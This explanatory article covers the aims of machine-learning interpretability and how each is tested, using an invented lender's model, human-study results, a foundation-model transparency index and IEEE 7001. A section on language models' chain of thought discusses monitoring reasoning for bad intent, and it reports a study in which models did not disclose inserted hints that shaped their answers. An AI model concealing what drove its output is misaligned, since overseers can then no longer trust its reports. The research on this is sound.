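# Simulatability, Transparency and Accountability as Aims of Interpretability, and How Each Is Tested

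## The aims called interpretability, with a small loan example

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the extent to which people can understand how a model works or why it gave a particular result. Interest in it grew as models moved into medicine, criminal justice and finance, where a wrong or unfair result can do real damage. The word covers several aims, and a system can meet one without meeting the others. Some people want an explanation they can read. Others want to look inside the model, to be sure that the explanation matches what the model does, or to predict its next output. Someone harmed by a decision may want to know who is responsible for it.

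### A model small enough to print

A *model* here is a procedure that takes in facts about a case, called *features*, and returns a result, using internal numbers that a computer has fitted to past cases. *ISO IEC DTS 6254*, a draft specification from two international standards bodies, defines a feature as a measurable property of an object or event, and an *output* as any information the system returns for a given input. The draft uses *decision* only for output that fulfils the system's task. If a credit model returns the number 0.6 and the word "refused", both are output, but only the word is the decision.

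In an invented example, a lender's model uses three features, each either present or absent: late payments (L), high debt (D) and a short credit history (H). The model returns a refusal score for every combination, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.55.

| Marks against the applicant | Refusal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | Approve |
| H | 0.2 | Approve |
| D | 0.3 | Approve |
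| L | 0.4 | Approve |
| L and D | 0.5 | Approve |
| L and H | 0.6 | Refuse |
| D and H | 0.8 | Refuse |
| L, D and H | 0.9 | Refuse |

Real credit models use similar features. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments, among other things. FICO also gave interpretability as a reason for choosing logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs each feature and adds up the results. (Its scores run the other way, so a high one is good news for the applicant.)

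The last column of the table shows that the model refuses anyone with a short history and at least one other mark. An applicant with late payments and high debt but a long record scores 0.5 and gets the loan. Taken alone, late payments raise the score most and a short history raises it least, yet a short history appears in every refusal. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes the same effect in complex models generally, where features interact, so the importance of any one of them can vary from case to case.

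An *explanation* is anything that conveys to a person how a model works or why it gave an output. The table above is a complete explanation. Few models in use would fit into eight rows, so developers often use a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate procedure or the model itself produces after training. LIME, a common program of this kind, queries the model on inputs close to the case being explained, fits a simple model to the outputs, and reports how much each feature counted in the simple model. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) contrasts post-hoc explanations with self-interpretable models, such as decision trees, which are their own explanations.

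Under the ISO/IEC draft, an explanation can also express either a rationale or a justification, as long as people can understand it. A *rationale* is the information on which the system based its decision. A *justification* is information that would be enough to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. A notice to a refused applicant can therefore qualify as an explanation without establishing whether it describes what happened inside the model.

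### How the catalogue of aims arose

By 2016, many papers were calling models interpretable without saying what that meant. Lipton surveyed the literature and concluded that the term was ill-defined and stood for several distinct ideas.

Lipton began with what people hoped to get from interpretability: grounds for trust, clues about cause and effect, models that hold up when conditions change, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair decisions. Lipton explained this mixed list by arguing that all of these are hard to write into the quantity that training optimises. A hospital or court that asks for an interpretable model has usually noticed that accuracy on test data leaves out something it cares about.

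Lipton sorted the properties that might meet these wishes into two families. Transparency concerns how the model works, and Lipton divided it further, according to whether a person can grasp the whole model, its separate parts or its training procedure. Post-hoc explanation covers anything else people can extract from a trained model, such as a sentence, a picture or a similar past case. People explain their own choices in this post-hoc way, though nobody can inspect the workings of the brain that made them. Lipton warned that developers who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy their readers may, on purpose or by accident, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. The paper advised anyone who claims a model is interpretable to fix a definition and show evidence that the model meets it.

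Murdoch and colleagues distinguish errors that can arise when a model is fitted to data from errors that can arise when the model is interpreted. They call the model's fit to the data *predictive accuracy*. *Descriptive accuracy* is the degree to which an interpretation method captures the relationships the model has learned. They also added *relevancy*, meaning that an interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want something different from the same genomics model.

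A hospital case that both papers discuss shows why descriptive accuracy alone is not enough. Researchers fitted a model of the risk of death to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, and the model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. An explanation that reported "asthma lowers the risk" would have had high descriptive accuracy, since the model had learned exactly that, and a check against the same records would not have revealed a problem. But a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to admit first would have given asthmatic patients lower priority. The researchers caught the problem because the form of the model let them examine the asthma term by itself and they knew enough medicine to find it odd.

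In the framework of Murdoch and colleagues, a developer who picks a simpler model can expect better descriptive accuracy but sometimes lower predictive accuracy, though how often this happens is in dispute. Post-hoc analysis doesn't change the model, so it can affect only descriptive accuracy.

Phillips and colleagues wrote for NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and their list reads like the start of a measurement programme. It has four principles:

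- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its workings. This sets no standard of quality.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipients understand what they get.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output. Whether the output was right is a separate matter.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions its designers had in mind, and only when it is confident enough. A program for identifying birds, given a photograph of an apple, should return no species.

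Phillips and colleagues knew of many attempts to measure the second and third of these but little work on the last. They also expected a tradeoff between meaning and accuracy. For example, a neuroscientist who explains a finding to a colleague in full detail is right to give an undergraduate a shorter, less exact version.

The catalogues overlap considerably. Descriptive accuracy and explanation accuracy are nearly the same, and relevancy and the meaningful principle both concern a particular audience. They differ most visibly over *simulatability*, a person's ability to work out a model's output themselves. Lipton treats it as the strictest form of transparency. Murdoch and colleagues treat it as a property of some simple models, such as short lists of rules, and say it brings high descriptive accuracy. Phillips and colleagues list it among the ways to measure whether an explanation is meaningful.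 So if a group of loan officers predicted the lender's model well, one could interpret the result as a fact about the model, the explanation or the loan officers.

Later lists were longer. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) collected 29 things that people hope explanations will help deliver, including accountability, debugging, informed consent and trust, from more than 100 publications. They matched each to the people most likely to want it, such as users, developers, deployers, regulators or those affected by the decisions. Only a minority of the publications had tested whether explanations help, while most merely claimed that they would.

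The vocabulary is also unsettled. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), explainability concerns "how" a system made a decision and interpretability concerns "why". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the two definitions. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some researchers distinguish the two words and others use them interchangeably. The published ISO/IEC specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses explainability as an umbrella term. The match between explanation and model has the most names. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found it called faithfulness, fidelity, descriptive accuracy, transparency, robustness and, more or less,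 in one paper, accountability.

### What each aim asks for

Because these labels are used inconsistently, it is safer to compare definitions. Three of the aims concern the person who receives an explanation. *Readability* is how easily that person can take it in. *Human interpretability* is how well people understand it, measured by their answers and response times on set tasks. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) recorded both, along with how easy people found the task. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems. An explanation can do well on all three and still misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with truth. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a persuasive explanation of it for the model's actual reasoning.

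*Fidelity* is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour. Much of the literature uses the term *faithfulness* instead, which Jacovi and Goldberg define more strictly as how accurately an explanation represents the model's true reasoning process. The difference matters because two models can behave alike but compute their results differently.

*Transparency* is how far people can inspect a model's workings, or the facts about how it was built and used. Computer scientists tend to mean the workings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, counts a model as transparent if it is understandable by itself. Standards bodies tend to mean disclosure. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a system is transparent when the relevant people receive appropriate information about it, which can include its data sources, design choices and limitations. The invented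 lender could claim transparency by publishing its table of scores without disclosing where the training data came from, or by doing the reverse.

*Simulatability* is measured by how well someone can predict a model's outputs from the model itself or from explanations of it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes this test as shifting attention from whether an explanation is faithful to the model's internal workings to whether it is useful to the person who receives it.

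*Accountability* is a relation between parties, whereas fidelity is a property of an explanation. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition: an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge, and the actor may face sanctions. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, sets out much the same conditions and concludes that too many of today's AI systems fail them. In the loan example, the actor would be the lender, or some person in it, and the forum might be a regulator, a court or the applicant. NIST holds that accountability presupposes transparency, but transparency is not sufficient, because a lender can publish everything without having to answer to a forum.

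### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers mostly relied on recognising interpretability when they saw it. They sorted possible tests by how closely each one resembles the real situation.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. To test an explanation meant to help doctors diagnose, experimenters have doctors use it to make diagnoses and count the errors. For the lender, loan officers would use the explanations while working through applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations that people write for one another, which is a sensible standard. Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence of success on a task, but that evidence is the hardest to obtain because experts' time is scarce and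 the experiments are hard to design well.

*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses human participants, but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Experimenters may show participants two explanations and ask which is better. In *forward simulation*, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. In *counterfactual simulation*, as Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it, participants also see the output and say what would need to change for the model to give a different one. In later experiments, including those in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the experimenters make the change and ask participants to predict the new output, which has become the more familiar meaning of the term.

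*Functionally grounded* evaluation uses no people. It judges the quality of an explanation by a *proxy measure*, a formal quantity that is easy to compute. The number of features a model uses is a common one. Such tests take little time or money, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. They want researchers to use results from each of the three kinds of evaluation to improve the others, and they propose using data on many tasks and methods to discover the underlying dimensions of interpretability. They also recommend that a researcher's claim match the test. For example, counting features does not show that a method helps loan officers.

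The scheme is still in use. *XALIGN* (2026), which had domain experts interpret a model's explanations on a real dataset, describes its evaluation as closest to the application-grounded kind. But tests with people remain rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) gathered 18,254 papers containing keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 included terms that suggested human involvement in evaluating a technique, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study. A keyword search will miss studies that use other terms, and some of the 18,254 papers may not have claimed to help anyone understand anything. Even if the true share were several times higher, most of the field's claims would be supported only by proxy measures or not at all.

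### Two notices for one applicant

Suppose someone applies to the lender with all three marks: late payments, high debt and a short credit history. The score is 0.9 and the lender refuses. Its letter has room for one reason, which could be "late payments" or "short credit history".

Both statements are true of the applicant. Each names a single feature in everyday words, and either would sound normal coming from a loan officer. But an applicant who reads "late payments" will try to pay on time, while one who reads "short credit history" may conclude that there is little to do except wait. An aim can help the lender choose between the letters only if they get different results on a test of that aim.

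## Readability and human comprehension

Experimenters can study how easily people understand an explanation without checking whether it is true. They can even write an explanation themselves that doesn't describe any real model, then count its parts, time the readers and score their answers.

### What makes an explanation easy to take in

The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. How much fits into one item depends on what the person already knows. In an example from *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Doshi-Velez and Kim call such units *cognitive chunks*. They suggest that the difficulty of an explanation depends on what its chunks are (raw measurements, familiar concepts or typical past cases), how many it has and how it combines them.

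Training changes what a reader can take in as one chunk. A clinician can group autism and ADHD as developmental diseases. A loan officer reads "short credit history" as one idea, but someone who has never borrowed may have to work out what a credit history is. Doshi-Velez and Kim also expect that some experts will prefer a larger explanation that confirms facts they know, and that someone deciding at a bedside needs a quicker explanation than a scientist who has hours. They offer these as hypotheses for experiments to test.

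Layout also affects how quickly and accurately people use an explanation. In pilot studies for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Isaac Lage and colleagues saw both change when they moved the blocks of text around the screen, changed the colours, turned rules into paragraphs or swapped "if A, then B" for "B if A". No format seems to be best for every task. In earlier experiments that Lage and colleagues review, people preferred decision tables for credit scoring and used them more accurately than other formats, but in games they preferred decision trees to tables.

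### Counting the parts

The easiest measure of readability to compute is a model's size, such as the number of rules in a list or branching points in a decision tree. One version, *sparsity*, measures how few features a model uses. Because a computer can count these quickly, developers can penalize size during training.

But a count depends on how someone writes the model down. The invented lender's decisions fill a table of eight rows, but they also fit on one line: refuse anyone with a short history and either late payments or high debt. The line drops the scores but gives the same decision for every applicant. Counts of different things are also hard to compare. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to rank a model that uses few features against one that uses few typical cases, since a single case can carry far more information than a feature. Lage and colleagues cite studies in which people sometimes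 found the larger model easier to understand.

### Which complications slow readers down

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments to find out which kinds of size matter. Each experiment recruited 150 people from Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk. Excluding everyone who failed the practice questions left about 370 of the 900 participants. Participants read *decision sets*, lists of rules that each link conditions to a recommendation. The rules concerned either what an alien would like to eat or which medicine would suit an alien's symptoms, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

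The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each recommendation (2 or 5), how often the same conditions recurred (2 to 5 times), and the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5). Some participants saw each concept named on its own line, while others saw it spelled out inside the rules. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one condition would make a recommendation right or wrong.

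The table gives the estimated change in the time taken to reach a correct answer, in seconds.

| Change to the explanation | Medicine version | Recipe version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each recommendation | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts spelled out in the rules, not named and defined | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 |

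New concepts added the most time. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance, although designers of decision sets had been working hard to reduce repetition. For length, the paper's text reports a statistically significant effect only in the recipe version, but its results table shows stronger evidence in the medicine version.

The result in the fourth row surprised the researchers, who had expected named concepts to help. In the loan example, the lender could define a "repayment concern" as late payments or high debt, and then refuse anyone with a short history and a repayment concern. This shortens the rule, but the reader has to look up the definition and apply it. Lage and colleagues suspect that the extra lines made the explanation harder to scan. The concepts were also new to everyone, so the result is not evidence against using terms that an expert already knows.

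None of these complications had a clear effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so people took longer over questions they found hard. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy dropped sharply. A study that reports only accuracy or only time can therefore miss a difficulty that appears in the other measure. Difficulty also depended on the task. In the experiments on length, questions about a changed condition took 14 to 21 seconds longer than plain predictions, and people got more of them wrong.

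The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble the output of a machine learning system, and they marked an answer correct if it followed from the rules on the screen. This is a sensible way to isolate how well people read the rules, but it does not test the rules' fidelity to a model.

### Counting the steps to an answer

Someone using a decision tree follows only one path through it, so the size of the whole tree may overstate the work. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, proposed counting the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on one input. In their example tree, one input reaches an answer after five branches and 17 operations, and another after ten branches and 32 operations. Under the lender's rule, a loan officer who checks credit history first can likewise approve anyone with a long history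 immediately, but may need three checks for someone with a short one.

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through the survey site Prolific and analysed responses from the 930 who answered a simple addition question correctly and said they had really tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, which passes the inputs through successive layers of weighted sums. The researchers trained all three on invented data with two to five features. They showed the tree as a diagram and the other two models as arithmetic worksheets. Participants calculated the model's output for one input, then said what the output would be after a small change to one feature, this time with no blanks for the arithmetic. Someone guessing would be right half the time on each question.

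| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54% for neural networks on the changed input was not statistically better than chance. On the original input, logistic regression had no clear advantage over the neural network, perhaps because the two worksheets looked so similar.

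People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some needed more than half an hour for a neural network. Accuracy fell clearly with the operation count for decision trees, but not for logistic regressions or neural networks. The operation counts for those two models also covered narrow ranges that did not overlap, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the number of operations from that of the model type. These results are too weak to support Slack and colleagues' general conclusion that more operations make people less accurate. They suggest more tentatively that people may struggle with models that need over 100 operations.

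An operation count also describes a computer's work better than a person's. At each branch of a tree, the program fetches a value, checks whether it has reached the end of the path and makes a comparison, whereas a person can see from the diagram where the path ends. The count also gives a multiplication the same weight as a yes-or-no check, though few people would find them equally easy.

### Feeling that one understands

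Researchers can also ask people how easy an explanation was. Lage and colleagues did so after every question, and the ratings largely followed the response times. Each new concept made an explanation seem about 0.2 points harder on a five-point scale. The researchers note that crowdworkers who finish faster earn more per hour and may rate a task as easy for that reason. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ratings did not predict performance.

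A bigger worry is that people can feel they understand something when they don't. In a 2002 study, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people explain how everyday objects work, and found that they had consistently overestimated their own understanding. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, cite this work and reject self-reports as a measure, because they cannot separate a sense of understanding from the real thing. Instead, they treat understanding as a set of abilities, which they group into six clusters. With examples from the invented lender, these are:

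- *Recognising*: an applicant can tell that the letter reports a refusal.
- *Assessing*: the applicant can judge whether the refusal was unreasonable.
- *Predicting*: a debt adviser can say whom the lender will refuse.
- *Intervening*: the adviser can work backwards from an approval to the change that would produce it.
- *Explaining*: a loan officer can describe which combinations of marks lead to refusal, and how.
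- *Designing*: a developer can specify a whole model that meets the lender's requirements.

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, although Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level and allow for exceptions. Not every purpose requires all six. In their example of software that ranks job applicants, a rejected candidate who suspects discrimination needs to assess one result, while an auditor must also predict whether the system will stay fair.

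The philosopher Maya Krishnan objects that abilities of this kind are a consequence of interpretability, not what it consists of. Someone might understand a system well but lack the words to explain it. Speith and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that they want a concept researchers can measure and do not claim to define the nature of understanding.

A second, opposite objection is that people may repeat an explanation without understanding it, or guess right by luck. Lucky guesses are a real problem for a model with only two outcomes. Someone who knew nothing about the lender and always answered "approve" would be right on five of the eight rows of its table. The reply is that good tests should ask people to rephrase an explanation or predict a range of altered cases.

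The readability measures probably wouldn't distinguish between the lender's two possible letters to the applicant with all three marks, one citing late payments and the other a short credit history. Readers should take about as long to read either letter, find both equally easy, and answer correctly when asked what reason the lender gave.

But if the applicant had no late payments, the score would fall only from 0.9 to 0.8, and the lender would still refuse. Removing only the high debt would lower the score to 0.6, and the lender would refuse again. Removing only the short history would lower it to 0.5, and the applicant would get the loan. Only one of the letters therefore names a mark whose removal reverses the decision. A test of intervening could reveal this difference, but an examiner would need the lender's table as well as the letter to grade it.

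### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers hope to check this text, called a *chain of thought*, for mistakes or signs of bad intent. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the reasoning of five models, including itself, from 0 to 4 on whether a user could follow it. The models' average scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum. The researchers included only correct answers to hard problems, and they chose not to mark reasoning down for length or wrong turns.

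In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested four kinds of reasoning text about the timing of events, each with 25 human readers. When readers rated whether they could follow each step without confusion, raw reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.46 out of 5, summaries of that reasoning scored 4.54, and correct solutions generated by a simple program scored 4.84. Readers also reported much higher mental demand for the raw R1 text (4.65) than for the program's solutions (2.31). Yet R1 had scored 99.2% with the model judge used by Emmons and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks, and the model judge rated whether the text made sense, while the human readers rated how hard it was to follow.

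The way a model is hosted can distort these measurements, as can the choice of judge and criteria. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that R1 and some other models often lapsed into nonsense phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist then repeated the R1 test through a different hosting company and posted the results on the forum LessWrong in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28, and the share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. Jose accepted that a faulty hosting set-up had probably contaminated the original results. The original finding is still cited as evidence of illegible reasoning, including in a paper from October 2026.

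The R1 rerun seems to suggest that more readable reasoning is more accurate, but a badly configured model could easily produce both worse text and worse answers. In a separate analysis, Jose had collected 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall relationship between legibility and correctness. A definition of readability can also create a link by including the quality of the reasoning. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a very large reasoning model, a judge model picks the more comprehensible of two chains of thought partly by looking for fewer reasoning flaws, so better reasoning will tend to win however hard it is to read. Emmons and colleagues avoid this by letting confused or mistaken reasoning count as legible.

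Comparisons across models suggest, if anything, the opposite. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models. They gave weaker models the opening part of a chain and checked whether they could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker ones less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked second to last in how much its reasoning helped. Longer chains generally helped more, so brevity is not a reliable sign of readability, since a short chain may omit steps that a less capable reader needs. But all of these readers were machines, and Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently.

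Training may push models away from ordinary language. Many developers use reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, so the reward puts no direct pressure on the model to keep its reasoning readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that this kind of training sets no limit on how far a model's language can drift from human language, whereas training on example texts does. They define the drift of a model π as

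LD(π) = E[D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))],

where x is a prompt, P gives the probabilities with which people would produce each combination of reasoning and answer, π gives the model's probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The average runs over prompts.

Sullivan and Koller also proved that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This does not establish that readable reasoning must reduce accuracy, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that earned the maximum reward would put all its probability on a single answer to each question, and that alone would make the drift infinite, however readable its reasoning was. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, and they leave open how much drift a practical task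 requires. They also cite some direct evidence of a tradeoff, DeepSeek's report that a penalty for mixing languages made its model's reasoning more readable but reduced its performance.

There is even less evidence on whether readable reasoning is more faithful. Bhambri and colleagues asked about "faithfulness", but their participants were judging whether the reasoning had gaps and fitted the given facts, which requires no knowledge of how the model works. Emmons and colleagues say that nobody can yet measure faithfulness directly, and under their definition, reasoning can be fully legible but uninformative about the final answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of three models whose answers had almost always included a particular item. Two of the models then included it less than 15% of the time. The inserted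 text had clearly influenced their answers, but, as the title indicates, the models did not report this.

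## Transparency and what seeing inside a model achieves

A readable explanation can leave out what shaped an answer, which is a reason to look at the model itself. Transparency can mean either that people can inspect the model's workings or that the company discloses facts about the model, such as its data, testing, purpose and ownership. Lipton uses the word for the workings. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, uses it only for disclosure and puts questions about the workings under "interpretability". The difference is easy to overlook because transparency is so widely favoured. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI included it, more than any other principle.

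Mittelstadt gives two reasons why a model may be a *black box*, meaning that observers cannot follow how it works. Its workings may be secret, or available but too complex to understand. Publishing the invented lender's eight-row table would solve both problems. If a company publishes the billions of numbers inside a language model, outsiders can run and study the model, but nobody can read those numbers as they would read the table.

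### The whole model, its parts and its training

Lipton sets a separate test for each level of transparency. The test for a whole model is simulatability, which means that a person should be able to take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. This is stricter than the prediction tests that share the name, because people can often predict an output without doing the arithmetic. What counts as a reasonable time is subjective, but human limits narrow the range of disagreement.

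A model is *decomposable* if every input, internal number and calculation has a meaning that someone could put into words. In a medical decision tree, for example, one branch might hold all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs fails this test, however few parts it has. Lipton also warns against trusting the weights in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results. A model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether its features include old age, infancy and weak immunity. (People at high risk are presumably more likely to get vaccinated.)

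The invented lender's model has a similar problem. A simple points system would reproduce all eight of its decisions by giving two points for a short history, one for late payments and one for high debt, and refusing anyone with three or more. A short history has the largest weight in the points system, but on its own it raises the score least in the lender's table. Both models are small enough to print and make identical decisions, but a reader would get opposite impressions from them of how much a short history matters.

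*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even with new data. This partly reassures a lender whose software refits its model automatically as new records arrive. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote in 2016, though it worked well in practice. Lipton adds that humans fail all three tests.

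On this analysis, a small neural network can be more transparent than a large linear model. Suppose a linear model adds up 10,000 weighted features, while a neural network passes ten features through five intermediate units to a single output. Working through the linear model by hand takes 10,000 multiplications, and working through the network takes 55, plus a simple step at each unit. At ten seconds per multiplication, the multiplications take about 28 hours for the linear model and about nine minutes for the network. Lipton concludes that no type of model is transparent by nature, since a long enough list of rules or a deep enough tree can also be harder to follow than a compact network.

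Linear models keep their advantage in algorithmic transparency, but to match a deep network's accuracy they often need hand-engineered features, which can be hard to interpret. A deep network tends to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least mean something to people. Lipton ran into this problem with clinical records, where linear models came close to a neural network's accuracy only by losing decomposability.

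Lipton's argument is sound, but it compares a very large model of one kind with a very small model of another. It gives no reason to think that the networks in commercial use are transparent, because they are far too large for anyone to work through by hand. When Slack and colleagues gave people small models of both kinds as worksheets, people did the first calculation about equally well with either, as one would expect from Lipton's argument.

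### Scoring what companies disclose

Disclosure is easier to score, because scorers can check whether a piece of information is public. The best-developed attempt is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These companies build *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Thirty-four indicators concern what went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model and its release, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Only IBM earned the point for licensed data, for example, which requires a company to name its five largest sources.

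Two members of the team independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then reply, and their corrections and new disclosures raised the scores by an average of 9.71 points. A company's total therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into responding to the scorers.

The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored between 26 and 46, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Companies earned 69% of the available points for disclosing their rules for users, but only 15% for disclosing the size and make-up of their training data. All but one published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release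 and published the results at release. Five named the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot judge whether a good test result reflects ability or memorization.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but part of the drop comes from changes to the index. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. The index also covered four companies for the first time, and these averaged only 21.5, while the nine companies in both editions averaged about 49. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the change in criteria, though its title reflects the usual interpretation of the drop. Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report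 also fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Five of the companies in the index had released their models' *weights*, the internal numbers that training produces, so the index can also be used to compare disclosure with openness of the workings. These five scored higher on average, but the link is weak. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released their weights and scored 32, 31 and 26, while Writer kept its weights private and scored 72. Releasing the weights earns only one point directly. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition, although a Swiss public consortium released a model with its data and training code.

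Wan and colleagues mention several reasons companies withhold information, including copyright lawsuits over training data, competition over computing power and the risk that publishing safety problems will lead to claims for damages. But IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, so these pressures don't make disclosure impossible.

A lender's further reason is that applicants may use what they learn to manipulate their scores. In Lipton's example, people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending the same as before, which makes them no more able to repay. If enough people do this, the score predicts repayment less accurately.

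An index of this kind measures how much a company discloses, so a company that publishes alarming results from a risk test earns the same point as one that publishes reassuring results. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks certain information and naming the supplier that has it. This is reasonable, since a developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they use, but the public still doesn't get the figure. The index also doesn't test whether readers understand what companies publish.

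### A standard with a level for each audience

The engineering organisation IEEE instead set levels of transparency for different audiences. Winfield and colleagues describe the draft standard, which covers robots as well as software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems. It defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and meaningful to the recipient. IEEE (2022) published the finished standard as IEEE 7001-2021. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, it also has five levels for each audience.

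The five audiences are users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each one, level 0 means no transparency, and every higher level is a requirement that a system either meets or fails. The table shortens the draft requirements for robots.

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
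| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and actions |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators build on one another, but a designer can offer users level 2 without level 1. Level 1 describes what a well-designed system would already have, and some higher levels were beyond what engineers could do at the time. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one audience, so a robot with a manual and nothing else would comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want assessors to list the result for each audience. They give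 an imaginary talking teddy bear levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public and level 2 for each of the three expert groups. They don't add these levels up. How much transparency is enough depends on the harm the system could do.

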